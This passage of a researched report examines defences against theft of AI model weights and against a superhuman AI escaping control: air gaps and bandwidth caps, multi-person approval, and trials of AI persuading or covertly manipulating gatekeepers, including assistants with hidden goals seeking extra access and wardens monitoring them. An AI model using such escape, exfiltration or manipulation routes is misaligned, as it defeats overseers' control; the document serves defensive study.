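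TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack* reports that the group GoldenJackal stole information from European governments' isolated systems at least three times, and that it also used USB drives. In Japan, malware spread inside the army's closed network for nearly a year before a soldier reported a slow computer in February 2025. Newsweek's *Fake USB Sticks Spread China-Linked Virus in Japan's Army* (2026) says that investigators found the malware on six of eight drives, which had been connected to more than 50 computers, nearly half of them handling classified data. The army's rules required such drives to be scanned. *陸自、マルウェア感染USBは隊員の持ち込みと判明 正規調達を経ず機密系システムで使用、入手経路は特定できず* (三村, 2026) reports that the army later found that one of its members had brought in the infected media outside official procurement, and that nobody had scanned it before use. India's air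 force chief warned in November 2026 that insiders also threaten the force's air-gapped networks, according to Hindustan Times' *Insider threats, network air gaps, secret rooms* (2026).

These cases don't show how often isolation works, because nobody can count the attacks it prevented. Park and colleagues cite South Korean authorities who reported that security incidents fell significantly after new rules required organisations to separate their networks. Other security improvements may explain part of the fall, but the fall is some evidence that imperfect isolation still helps.

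### When the attacker starts inside

The laboratory experiments start with malware already on the isolated machine, but getting it there is the hardest part of most real attacks. Attackers who get in on a USB drive can often get data out the same way. A drive can carry far more data than fan noise can, so they have had little reason to use the slower channels. ESET therefore advises defenders to block the methods attackers use before worrying about theoretical ones. This is good advice against ordinary attackers, although they might turn to other channels if defenders eliminated USB drives.

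The priorities change if the attacker is a superhuman AI system that its owners have put on the isolated machine. The experiments' main assumption, that the attacker is already inside, then holds from the start. But the system still needs a receiver. A spy can place one near the building in advance, while the AI system would have to find an accomplice or use a device that happened to be in range. Keeping phones and other electronics away from the machine is therefore useful even if the shielding is imperfect. However, the owners presumably want the system's answers, and those can also carry hidden information.

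### Two terabytes at a gigabyte a day

The owners can still limit how much data leaves. If they allow one gigabyte a day, two terabytes of weights would take 2,000 days to send, or about five and a half years. A cleverer sender cannot shorten this if the weights contain two terabytes of information that the receiver lacks, because a gigabyte can encode only a fixed number of distinct messages.

Suppose the secret is one of 16 equally likely four-bit files, but only three bits get out. Three bits can form only eight different messages, and the receiver can make only one guess for each. At most eight of the 16 files can therefore lead to a correct guess. In general, if a secret consists of S random bits and only R of them can leave, the receiver reconstructs the whole secret with probability at most

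2^(R−S).

A receiver who is just 100 bits short has less than one chance in 10³⁰.

Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to cap the outbound data rate, so that the cap holds even if a theft goes unnoticed. They assume that the weights are much larger than the necessary outputs, and call for other controls where they are not. They suggest keeping outputs small by combining results before sending them and removing a model's written reasoning from its answers.

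A cap on outgoing data suits a research model that produces a few reports a day much better than a popular service. If a company sends its customers a terabyte of answers a day, the cap must be at least that high, and two terabytes could leave in two days. A thief who used the whole link would cut off every customer, and someone would notice. If the thief could use only 1 per cent of it unnoticed, the theft would take 200 days. The company would then be relying on detection as well as the counting argument.

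### Smaller targets and other exits

The bound depends on how much information the receiver lacks, which may be much less than the size of the file. Rounding each weight from 16 bits to 4 would shrink two terabytes to 500 gigabytes and cut the time to 500 days, and the rounded model might work almost as well. Someone who already had a similar model might need only the differences. A thief might also do without the weights and train an imitation on the model's answers.

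Other secrets are so small that the limit hardly matters. At a gigabyte a day, a 256-bit key takes about 3 milliseconds to send, and a single well-chosen bit may be enough to reveal the most damaging fact. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that a brief conversation or a look at a screen can convey some of the techniques and know-how that developers use to improve AI systems. A competitor who learned enough of them might not need to steal the weights.

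The cap also limits only the link it controls. At its peak rate, the video-cable channel could carry 87 gigabytes a day, so a company that caps its network at one gigabyte a day also needs shielding. A single portable drive can hold the entire model. The draft standard requires encrypted drives for transfers that exceed the cap, so guards have to control those drives as carefully as the network. If three buildings each hold the weights and each may send a gigabyte a day, an attacker who can use all three links needs only 667 days to extract the model.

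### Security levels for model weights

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, defines five security levels for AI companies. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes Security Level 1 (SL1) as protection against amateurs, SL3 as protection against crime syndicates or insiders, and SL5 as protection for a company that is a state's priority target. The report identifies 38 distinct attack methods, according to a summary of the same name by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

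Thiergart and colleagues compare the SL5 attacker to 1,000 experts who are years ahead of public knowledge and spend years and up to $1 billion on an operation. This is a much more demanding threat model than most companies use, but it still describes a human organisation. A superhuman AI system might surpass those experts in skill while lacking their money, staff and access to buildings. Nevo points out in RAND's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026) that states can also combine digital, physical and insider attacks.

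In May 2025, Anthropic announced that it had introduced preliminary limits on outbound bandwidth from the environments where it keeps its model weights. The limits were among more than 100 security controls, one of which requires two people to authorise access to the weights. Unusual bandwidth use can reveal a theft in progress, and the company's systems can then block the traffic. Anthropic expected eventually to set the limits low enough that stealing the weights before being detected would be very difficult. The controls were mainly meant to protect against sophisticated non-state attackers, a less demanding goal than SL5.

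RAND says many leading AI companies now use the security standard that came from Nevo's work on model weights, though this doesn't mean they have reached its highest level, SL5. The task force behind the SL5 draft hopes to make that level achievable by 2028 or 2029. The draft's first version leaves the exact bandwidth limits undecided.

The draft also treats a misaligned AI model, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, as a kind of insider threat. Thiergart and colleagues expect many of the defences against states to help, but have not yet included any specific to this threat. Some existing rules should make it harder for a model to escape. For example, code must pass tests and carry a digital signature before it can run in an enclave with the weights. But to keep research moving quickly, a model's own experiments may run elsewhere on the isolated network without full human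 review of the code. Those experiments run in confined environments with limited privileges, and the owners have to trust that the confinement works.

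## The record of threshold control in use

The draft SL5 standard requires two authorised people to be in the room at all times, which is a simple form of threshold control with k equal to 2. The cases on record mostly tested assumptions that no proof about shares can guarantee: that the parties were really separate, that they knew what they were approving, and that enough of them were available when needed.

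### Two people for nuclear weapons

The US military requires at least two authorised people to be present whenever anyone is with a nuclear weapon, and each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. To launch Minuteman missiles, two officers in an underground control centre must turn switches at the same time, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. Normally a second crew in another control centre must also agree, so a launch takes four people.

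No country has ever disclosed an unauthorised launch or nuclear detonation. The two-person rule has probably helped prevent them, but so have guards, coded locks and staff screening, and nobody outside the nuclear programmes knows how often anyone has attempted one.

The two-person rule works only if the second person checks. In August 2007, airmen in North Dakota loaded six cruise missiles onto a bomber without noticing that they carried nuclear warheads. Several people in turn had skipped the required checks, perhaps because each expected a colleague to do them. The bomber flew to Louisiana, and about 36 hours passed before anyone realised the mistake.

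The rule also applies only to the people who handle the weapons and carry out orders. The US president can order a nuclear attack alone, so at that level k is 1. An attacker who deceived the president would not need to deceive the crews, who check whether an order is genuine but not whether it is justified.

### The internet's root key

Computers find websites by looking up names in the Domain Name System. The top level of this system, the root zone, lists the servers responsible for endings such as .com and .nl. Digital signatures let a computer check that these entries are genuine, and the signatures all depend on one root key.

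IANA, part of the internet body ICANN, manages the root zone's key-signing key (KSK). Its *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires the key to stay inside tamper-resistant devices, and 3 of 7 "crypto officers" to take part before staff can use a device. The officers come from separate organisations with no ties to ICANN or to Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone. The backups are encrypted with another key, which IANA splits among seven people so that any five can recover it. Once a year, each of the seven must prove that they still have their share.

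The officers normally meet every three months, in California or Virginia, to sign enough material for the next three months. According to IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles*, a witness records every departure from the script, an outside auditor attends, and IANA tries to have at least four officers there in case one cannot act. Small departures are common. In LACNIC's *DNS Root Key Signing*, a crypto officer describes the 57th ceremony as the first in two years without departures.

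Nobody has reported a theft or misuse of the root key since the ceremonies began in 2010. According to a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS (*ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表*, 2026), ICANN switched to a new root key on schedule in October 2026 but was still assessing reports that the change had affected some systems.

The arrangement was most strained in 2020. The day before the February ceremony, a safe would not open. Kühne reports in *Managing the Trust Anchor of the DNS against Adversity* that drilling it took about 20 hours over two days. Then the pandemic kept the officers at home, and four of them handed their credentials to IANA staff for the April ceremony. While IANA was still considering its options, Myasoedov (2020) objected on a mailing list that using the credentials without the officers present would "shatter confidence" in the model.

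ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* described the precautions. Each officer's items went to a different employee, the officers followed the ceremony remotely, and anyone could watch it online. The staff also signed nine months of material to avoid meeting again that year. The ceremony still formally met the 3-of-7 rule, but employees of a single organisation held all the credentials used.

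In an emergency, IANA can get the officers' credentials without the officers. The credentials stay in safe-deposit boxes at the sites, and the officers take home the keys to the boxes. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) allows staff to drill the boxes open on film if the officers cannot come and the signatures are about to expire. Staff cannot override the 5-of-7 rule in a similar way, because four shares are not enough to recover a key. If every device fails and too few share holders are available, staff have to create a new root key. An attacker trying to bypass the officers might therefore cause or fake an emergency, though the filming and the number of staff involved would make this hard to hide.

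The ceremonies do not protect the root key from cryptanalysis. It is a 2,048-bit RSA key, so anyone who could factor numbers of that size could derive the private key from the public key without the officers' participation. IANA's policy relies on the key resisting cryptanalysis for about five years, and its recovery procedure includes a plan in case someone derives the key sooner.

### Thefts with enough signatures

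Cryptocurrency thefts are the best-documented failures of threshold control, because anyone can inspect the transactions and no bank can reverse them.

In 2022 the Ronin bridge, which moved cryptocurrency between two networks, paid out whenever 5 of 9 validators signed. Each validator was a computer with its own key. According to Ronin's *Back to Building*, the games company Sky Mavis ran four validators. An attacker tricked one of its employees, got into its systems and took control of all four. The fifth validator the attacker needed belonged to a separate organisation, Axie DAO, which had let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf in November 2021 to cope with heavy demand. They ended the arrangement in December, but nobody revoked the permission. In March 2022 the attacker used the five signatures to take 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a currency tied to the dollar, together worth well over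 $500 million.

The five-signature rule depended on each key representing an independent decision, but a single company could produce all five signatures. Sky Mavis also did not track large withdrawals, and it discovered the theft six days later, when a user could not withdraw 5,000 ether.

Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) explains that the company had required only five signatures because some validators kept falling behind the network. The company raised the threshold to eight, blamed the small number of validators, and later set a long-term goal of more than 100.

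More validators do not help if one flaw affects them all. White's *Chainflip loses $12 million to apparent key compromise* reports that Chainflip, a service for exchanging cryptocurrencies, had 150 validators and needed signatures from 100 of them. It still lost about $12.6 million on 21 November 2026. Onchain Diary's *Chainflip* reports the company's finding that a flaw in a shared networking library let the attacker copy key shares from the validators' machines. Chainflip replaced its key every three days, but the attacker joined the network only a day before the theft.

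In February 2025, attackers stole about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit without needing the keys. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korea. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) reports that at least three people had to approve each transaction. The people who approved the theft transaction were all authorised to do so.

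*Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, in Communications of the ACM, describes how the attackers altered the web page that Bybit's signers used to approve transactions, which belonged to an outside supplier, Safe{Wallet}. The page showed a routine transfer from Bybit's offline store of ether to its online one, but the signatures gave the attackers control of the offline store. The signers did not check the full details on their separate hardware devices. Bybit (2025) said on the day of the theft that the attack had "masked the signing interface".

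Even ten signers would probably have approved the transfer if they had all looked at the same page. Another signer is a check only if they learn about the transaction in a different way, such as from a device the attacker has not reached or by calling the person who requested the transfer. Bybit also had an AI system that looked for suspicious withdrawals, but a transfer that the right people have approved can look normal. A superhuman attacker might also find it easier to change what several officers see than to persuade each of them.

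Threshold control also takes time, so some services don't use it. Exchanges keep part of their money in online wallets that pay customers without human approval. On 29 October 2026, attackers took about $6.3 billion from such wallets at Binance, most of it in about 20 minutes. Donnelly (2026) writes in *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* that nobody stole Binance's keys and that its own systems signed every transaction. The attackers did not have to deceive a second officer, who might have objected.

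### An election that nobody could count

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) chooses its officers in online elections with encrypted votes. In 2025 the three members of the election committee each held part of the decryption key, and all three parts were required so that no two members could secretly read people's votes. After the vote, IACR (2025) announced that one member had irretrievably lost their part, "an honest but unfortunate human mistake". Nobody could decrypt the result, so the association declared the election void and started a new one.

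Under a 3-of-3 rule, one lost key is enough to stop the count. Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* identifies the trustee who lost the key as Moti Yung, a cryptographer who had helped develop methods for renewing secret shares, so a lack of expertise was not the problem. The association adopted a 2-of-3 rule and promised written instructions for the trustees. One trustee can now lose a key without stopping the count, but any two together can read the votes.

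### Choosing k and n

A higher k makes theft harder and loss more likely. Suppose that each share has a 5 per cent chance of being stolen and a 5 per cent chance of being lost while the secret matters, and that these events are all independent. Under a 3-of-3 rule, a thief needs every share, which has a probability of

0.05³ = 0.000125, or 1 in 8,000.

But the owners lose the secret if even one share goes missing, which has a probability of

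1 − 0.95³ ≈ 0.143, or about 1 in 7.

Under a 2-of-3 rule, theft and loss each require two or more shares, so both have a probability of

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.00725, or about 1 in 138.

The same calculation for the other rules gives:

| Rule | Where it applied | Chance of theft | Chance of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | IACR election, before | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 7 |
| 2 of 3 | IACR election, after | 1 in 138 | 1 in 138 |
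| 3 of 7 | Using the root key | 1 in 266 | 1 in 166,000 |
| 5 of 7 | Recovering the root key's backups | 1 in 166,000 | 1 in 266 |
| 5 of 9 | Ronin, before | 1 in 30,000 | 1 in 30,000 |
| 8 of 9 | Ronin, after | 1 in 3 billion | 1 in 14 |

The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of failure would do. IANA needs its officers four times a year, and absences are common, so a low threshold makes sense for them. It needs the backup shares only after a disaster, and it can create a new root key if they are lost, so their threshold can be higher.

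The IACR's original rule was also more reasonable than it looks. The association had to hold a second election after losing a key, but a leak would have exposed the votes permanently. A 3-of-5 rule would reduce both risks to about 1 in 860, lower than under a 2-of-3 rule, but the association would have to find five trustworthy people.

The figures in the table assume independence, so they are not reliable estimates for these systems. On the same assumptions, the chance that a thief gets at least 100 of 150 shares is about 10⁻⁹¹, yet Chainflip's attacker got that many. If a single flaw has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing every share, the risk of theft is at least 1 in 1,000, whatever k and n are.

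### Attempts that nobody reports

Case reports cannot show how often threshold control works. If a second officer refuses a fraudulent payment, the bank has little reason to announce it, and an attacker who learns that two signatures are required and gives up leaves nothing to report. Two known thefts could mean that the rule failed in two of four serious attacks or in two of a thousand.

The reports are also a skewed sample of the failures, because a cryptocurrency theft becomes public within days at most, while someone who copies a secret may never be discovered. Investigators have linked the Ronin, Bybit and Binance thefts to North Korea, so these cases may reflect one country's hackers more than attackers in general. The thefts do show that an attacker can collect enough signatures without persuading anyone to take part knowingly.

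### Model weights and AI chips

AI companies have begun to apply threshold control to model weights. Anthropic recommended in 2023 that nobody at an AI company have permanent access to critical systems, and that staff have to ask a colleague for temporary access and give a reason. Its 2025 security controls require two people to authorise access to its weights. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that access to the research systems that store its weights needs approval from more than one person and expires.

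The companies have published much less about how they choose the approvers, what the approvers see, and who can override them in an emergency. Those details mattered most at Ronin, Bybit and IANA. If two engineers approve requests on the same internal web page, an attacker who controls the page may be able to get both approvals even if both engineers are honest. If an AI system also writes the requests, the engineers depend on its account of what the access is for.

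A company could encrypt its weights and split the key among several people, so that no administrator could decrypt them alone. This would protect stored weights better than weights in use, because the machines that run the model need the weights in usable form. Like Shamir's cheque-signing device, those machines would hold the whole secret while they worked, so an attacker inside them would not need anyone's approval.

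Some researchers want to extend joint control to AI chips. In 2024 a group led by Girish Sastry and Lennart Heim suggested requiring several parties to consent before a large cluster of chips could carry out a risky training run. Tegmark and Omohundro's digital tokens would instead let a single regulator decide whether AI chips keep running.

Suppose five governments share control of a data centre, and its chips run only if at least three of the governments sign a new approval each month. No two governments can keep it running alone, and any three can stop it by refusing to sign. Requiring four signatures would be safer if an AI system had deceived some of the governments, but it would also let any two shut down a rival's legitimate work. The choice of k is again a trade-off, but here the risk of a higher k is an unwanted shutdown rather than a lost key.

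Such a scheme would be much harder to protect than the root key, which sits in a few devices at two guarded sites. There are millions of AI chips, and they would have to resist tampering by their owners, who keep them in their own buildings and may want to evade the rule. The governments would also have to know what a training run would do before they signed, or they would be in the same position as Bybit's signers.

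Approvals that expire at least limit the damage from a mistake. IANA already limits each signature made with the root key to at most 21 days. But in 2020 it had to prepare nine months of signatures in advance because of the pandemic. A data centre with a similar stockpile of approvals could keep running for nine months after the governments had changed their minds.

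## Experiments on whether AI can persuade the people in control

Bybit's signers approved a theft because a web page deceived them. An AI system might instead try to convince the people in charge to make an exception. Researchers have measured how well AI systems persuade members of the public, but have done much less research on people who are guarding something.

### Five games with a gatekeeper

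The best-known evidence is a handful of role-plays that began in 2002. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argued that a superhuman AI system would talk its way out of any sealed computer. Others replied that they could keep saying no. So Yudkowsky played the AI system, and a doubter played the gatekeeper, in a private text chat of at least two hours. Yudkowsky offered the gatekeeper $10 in the first game and $20 in the second for holding out. Both gatekeepers let the system out.

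Yudkowsky's later blog post *Shut up and do the impossible!* describes three more games, against people who offered to pay thousands of dollars if they gave in. Yudkowsky won the first and lost the other two, for a total of three wins in five games.

Even if these games were a fair sample, three wins in five would be consistent with any success rate from about 15 to 95 per cent. Gatekeepers with little to lose gave in in both games, and those with thousands at stake gave in in one of three, but if the stakes made no difference, three wins would still be split this way 30 per cent of the time. The sample was also far from random, because after the first two games Yudkowsky's policy was to play only against people who wanted to confine AI systems in this way and could not imagine being persuaded. The players kept the conversations secret, so nobody else can check whether the gatekeepers behaved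 as they would with a real AI system and a real danger.

The rules Yudkowsky wrote after the second game also prohibited most of what a sensible guard would do. The gatekeeper had to decide alone, keep talking and not consult friends. If they asked for a week to think, the game skipped ahead a week. The AI player could not offer real bribes or win by a trick. Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence" and suggested trying a committee of gatekeepers. Other players have since reported a release, in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, and a defeat for the AI player, in *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating*.

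Before the game, the second gatekeeper said they could not imagine anything that even a superhuman AI could say to get out, but they then released an AI played by a human. People's confidence that they can resist persuasion is therefore weak evidence that they will.

### Debate champions and canvassers

Controlled trials give much firmer numbers, though for less serious decisions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI system or a human persuader, typically for 14 minutes, then rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was an AI or a human. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion, compared with a chat on a neutral topic,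 and how much further the AI systems moved it.

| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI systems' lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Many returned for about eight hours of coaching with the AI systems that had beaten them, but still trailed by 4.1 points.

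In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a real £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, while the AI system increased it by 21.3 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues asked people about the policies again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. That is more reassuring for elections than for the bank, where an officer has to stay persuaded only long enough to sign. But a 13-point shift in opinion doesn't translate into a 13 per cent chance of breaking a rule, because the people in the study had no duty to resist and changing their minds cost them at most £1.

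### Eight weeks of covert argument

An AI system that works alongside its overseers might try to influence them gradually. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this by giving 3,160 people a general-purpose chatbot. After four weeks of normal use, the researchers secretly instructed some people's chatbots to spend eight weeks arguing against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group kept the normal chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

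The covert arguments moved support for paying everyone $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, and the open conversation moved it by 21 points. The 1-point change is too small to distinguish from zero, although a broader measure based on three questions showed a slight effect.

Part of the explanation is that the chatbot had few openings to bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the people it was meant to persuade never encountered the subject. But people whose earlier conversations offered more openings heard the arguments more than twice as often and were no more persuaded. Velez and colleagues suggest that a passing mention is much less persuasive than a sustained discussion.

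This is reassuring about hidden influence on the general public. But a bank officer who reviews an AI system's payment requests deals with the subject every day and listens to the system's case as part of the job, so the open-conversation result is probably the better guide for that case.

Users also rated the covert chatbot slightly higher for trying to persuade them, by 0.13 points on a five-point scale. Researchers can detect a difference that small among thousands of people, but a single officer could not. Persuasion was far more obvious in the open conversation, which suggests that an AI system may have to choose between being effective and being unnoticed.

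### Closer to breaking a rule

There seems to be no published trial in which an AI system tried to persuade employees to break a rule they were responsible for enforcing. The larger experiments in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) are about public policy, finance and health. Three small trials come closer to that situation.

In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) asked 120 online volunteers to make decisions in made-up scenarios with an AI assistant that sometimes had a hidden goal. In one scenario, a coding assistant tried to get access to the volunteer's entire home folder. Across the scenarios, 65.4 per cent of decisions matched the hidden goal when the volunteers had no protection. That figure includes any decisions they would have made anyway, so it overstates the assistant's influence.

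In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025) had 15 people set up the security of a work computer with a chatbot's help. The chatbot gave good advice on the first three tasks and harmful advice on the last two. Eight people followed all the harmful advice and four followed some of it. The participants had no internet access, so they could not look anything up.

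In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), 22 people exchanged messages for a week with two partners, without knowing that one was an AI system. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. The AI system succeeded with 46 per cent of them and the human partners with 18 per cent. The two partners recommended different apps, which may explain some of the gap.

None of the participants in these three trials was guarding anything. Real guards would know the rule, might expect someone to try to talk them out of it, and could lose their jobs for breaking it. But a superhuman system would presumably be much more persuasive than the models tested. We can't tell from this evidence which difference matters more.

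### Three people in series

Vermeer and Heitzenrater accept that an AI system might persuade one person, but argue that requiring several people in turn can reliably make its chance of success vanishingly small. Suppose that three officers must all approve an action and that the system has a 10 per cent chance of persuading each of them. If they yield independently, the chance that all three do is

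0.1³ = 0.001, or 0.1 per cent.

Now suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the system finds a single approach that works on everyone. For each officer's total risk to stay at 10 per cent, the chance that they yield when there is no such approach must be (0.10 − 0.05)/0.95, or about 5.3 per cent. The chance that all three yield is then

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.0501, or about 5 per cent.

That is 50 times the earlier figure, and further officers barely reduce it:

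| Officers who must all agree | If they yield independently | With a 5% chance of a common approach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.00% |

RAND's conclusion therefore holds only if the chance of a common approach is also tiny. Even at 0.1 per cent, the total for three officers would be about 0.2 per cent, twice the figure for independent officers.

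Uncertainty about how persuasive the attacker is has a similar effect. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the system succeeds with each officer 90 per cent of the time, and that otherwise it succeeds with each only 1 per cent of the time. Each officer's overall risk is still about 10 per cent, but the chance that all three yield is about 7.3 per cent, even though no single argument works on everyone. For a system more capable than any yet tested, this uncertainty may be the hardest common cause to reduce.

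There is little evidence on how far people share weaknesses. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems were more persuasive than humans by a statistically significant margin in 45 of the 49 subgroups they examined, so choosing officers from different backgrounds might not ensure that one of them is immune to persuasion. Wachowiak and colleagues gave the assistant a profile of the volunteer in some conversations and found that this did not make it significantly more persuasive. The same approach may therefore work without being tailored to the person, though the trial was too small to rule out a benefit from tailoring.

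Officers can also influence one another. In an experiment described in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), some people talked to a persuasive AI system alone, and others talked to it alongside a second AI system that let itself be persuaded. People tended to follow the second system. If officers react to colleagues in the same way, the second officer should decide before seeing the first one's decision.

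A company could measure the common cause directly by putting the same improper but harmless request to 200 pairs of employees, each employee working separately, and counting how often both agreed. With each employee agreeing 10 per cent of the time, both would agree in about two pairs if their decisions were independent, but in about ten if a common cause made both agree 5 per cent of the time.

Detection matters here too. If each attempt has a 0.1 per cent chance of success, a thousand independent attempts have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The officers therefore need to report improper requests as well as refuse them, and somebody has to act on the reports.

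### Defences for people with authority

The best-tested defence is a separate source of advice. Wachowiak and colleagues had a second AI model, called a warden, read each conversation and privately alert the volunteer to suspected manipulation. The share of decisions that matched the hidden goal fell from 65.4 to 30.4 per cent. If three such people decided independently, the warden would reduce the chance that all of them yielded from 28 to 3 per cent. But if all three relied on the same warden, an AI system that learned to get past it would remove everyone's protection at once. The warnings also led volunteers working with an honest assistant to make the right decision 8.6 percentage points less often.

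The warden in that trial was a weaker model than the assistant it watched. In simulated conversations, where AI models took the volunteers' place, the assistant achieved its hidden goal 34.7 per cent of the time without a warden, 13.5 per cent with a weak one and 10.8 per cent with one as capable as itself. The weak warden's result is encouraging because any warden watching a superhuman system might have to be weaker than it. However, individual models were bad at predicting what the human volunteers would do.

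Warning people in advance may also help. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), telling people that a chatbot intended to persuade them made it less persuasive. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which merely labelling a message as AI-generated did not reduce its persuasiveness. Officers should therefore probably be told what the system might try to persuade them to do, as well as that it is an AI.

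Good evidence also supports limiting contact. The AI systems in the debating trial wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI systems to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the systems lost their lead over the coached debaters. They were still as persuasive as the debaters, so the limit reduced the risk but didn't remove it. A bank could be much stricter and let its system submit only an amount, a payee and a reason chosen from a list.

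Rotating the officers is meant to stop the system from building a relationship with any of them. Nobody seems to have tested this, and the indirect evidence is weak. In the eight-week experiment, people's trust in the chatbot grew during the first month, but those who trusted it were not significantly easier to persuade. Rotation also exposes more people to the system. If one person in ten is permanently susceptible and the bank replaces all three officers every month, the chance that all three serving officers are susceptible in at least one month of the year is about 1.2 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent if the same three stay.

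Fixed procedures can restore the options that the role-plays took away. A commenter on *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating* said they would respond to a real AI system's plausible proposal by thinking about it overnight and asking other people. A bank could make both steps compulsory for any exception. The evidence for this is also indirect. Lit and colleagues found that people trusted bad advice least when it contradicted what they already knew, so teaching officers a clear rule in advance should help. Procedures can also make the smallest sufficient permission the default. When the warden made volunteers wary of an honest coding assistant, they typically offered it specific files instead of the folder it had asked for.

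The bank could also give approval authority only to officers who never talk to the system. The system would then have to persuade an employee, who would have to persuade an officer. In all these trials, the persuader spoke directly to the person making the decision, so we don't know how much of an AI system's advantage would remain if a human relayed its arguments.

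## Implementation flaws in systems whose proofs are sound

Even if no AI system could persuade the bank's officers, the bank would still depend on its equipment. Real systems with correct proofs have often failed because one of the proof's assumptions was false.

### VENONA

In the 1940s Soviet diplomats and spies encrypted their telegrams with one-time pads. Clerks used a codebook to turn words into numbers, then added key digits from the pad. The United States began trying to read the telegrams in 1943, in a project later called VENONA. According to *Venona* (Hatch, 2022), it succeeded with some of them because the Soviets had used some pages of the pads twice.

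Suppose two messages contain the digits 3 and 9 at the same place, and both clerks add the same key digit, 7, ignoring any carried 1. They send 0 and 6. The difference is 6, the same as between the original digits, and it would be 6 for any key digit if borrows are ignored too. Subtracting one encrypted message from the other therefore removes the key and leaves a result that depends only on the two messages, which are far from random. Shannon estimated that English is about half redundant, so the difference provides roughly enough information to determine two English messages, and a good enough analyst might recover most of both. Once its key is reused, the pad no longer guarantees secrecy against a sufficiently skilled analyst.

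The Soviet codebook made the work much harder. Hatch notes that analysts could not always recover a message even when a page had been used twice, and that they had to develop new statistical methods. According to *VENONA An Overview*, a US National Security Agency article, they succeeded without supercomputers, captured pads or a stolen codebook. The United States eventually published some 2,900 of the messages, according to the CIA. A more capable opponent would presumably have used the same mistake to read more of them.

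Historians usually blame the pressure of war for the duplicate pages. Light Blue Touchpaper (2018), a blog by security researchers, suggests that the Soviets may have thought using a page twice was safe enough. Either way, the duplicates went to different places, so clerks could not notice them, and a clerk who followed every instruction could still send a message that the Americans could read.

The repair is to ensure that the pad's maker never issues the same key twice and that its users never reuse one. Software can delete each stretch of key as it is used, but restoring an old backup brings the deleted key back. Two offices with copies of the same drive also need to use separate parts of its key for sending.

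### Quantum keys and real detectors

Quantum key distribution (QKD) lets two people, Alice and Bob, create a shared random key over an optical link, so nobody has to carry a one-time pad from one to the other. In the most common version, Alice sends single photons, each carrying a random bit in one of two encodings. Bob guesses which encoding to measure for each photon, and a wrong guess gives him a random bit. They then announce their encodings, but not the bits, and keep only the bits for which the encodings matched.

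An eavesdropper who measures each photon and sends on a replacement has to guess the encoding. Half the guesses are wrong, and half of those give Bob the wrong bit, so about a quarter of the bits Alice and Bob keep will disagree. If they compare 100 of them, the chance of seeing no errors is 0.75¹⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻¹³. The full proofs cover every attack that quantum mechanics allows on the photons, including those by an attacker with unlimited computing power.

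Those proofs describe ideal equipment. *Hacking commercial quantum cryptography systems by tailored bright illumination* (2010) demonstrated that an attacker could fully control the receiver's detectors in two commercial quantum key distribution (QKD) systems, although the proofs assumed that those detectors would accurately register what arrived. *Device-Independent Quantum Key Distribution* (2025), a review, lists less dramatic gaps. For example, proofs treat detectors as uniformly efficient and precisely timed, but real ones are neither. Light sources also sometimes emit several photons, and an eavesdropper can keep one of the extras without causing errors.

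Engineers can close each gap once somebody has found it. *Cybersecurity of Quantum Key Distribution Implementations* (2025) proposes a more systematic search for gaps, borrowed from ordinary computer security. The defender lists every interface an attacker can reach, then tries unusual inputs on each one. This should find many flaws, but the attacks tried may be incomplete, as with any list of attacks.

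### Why security agencies prefer other methods

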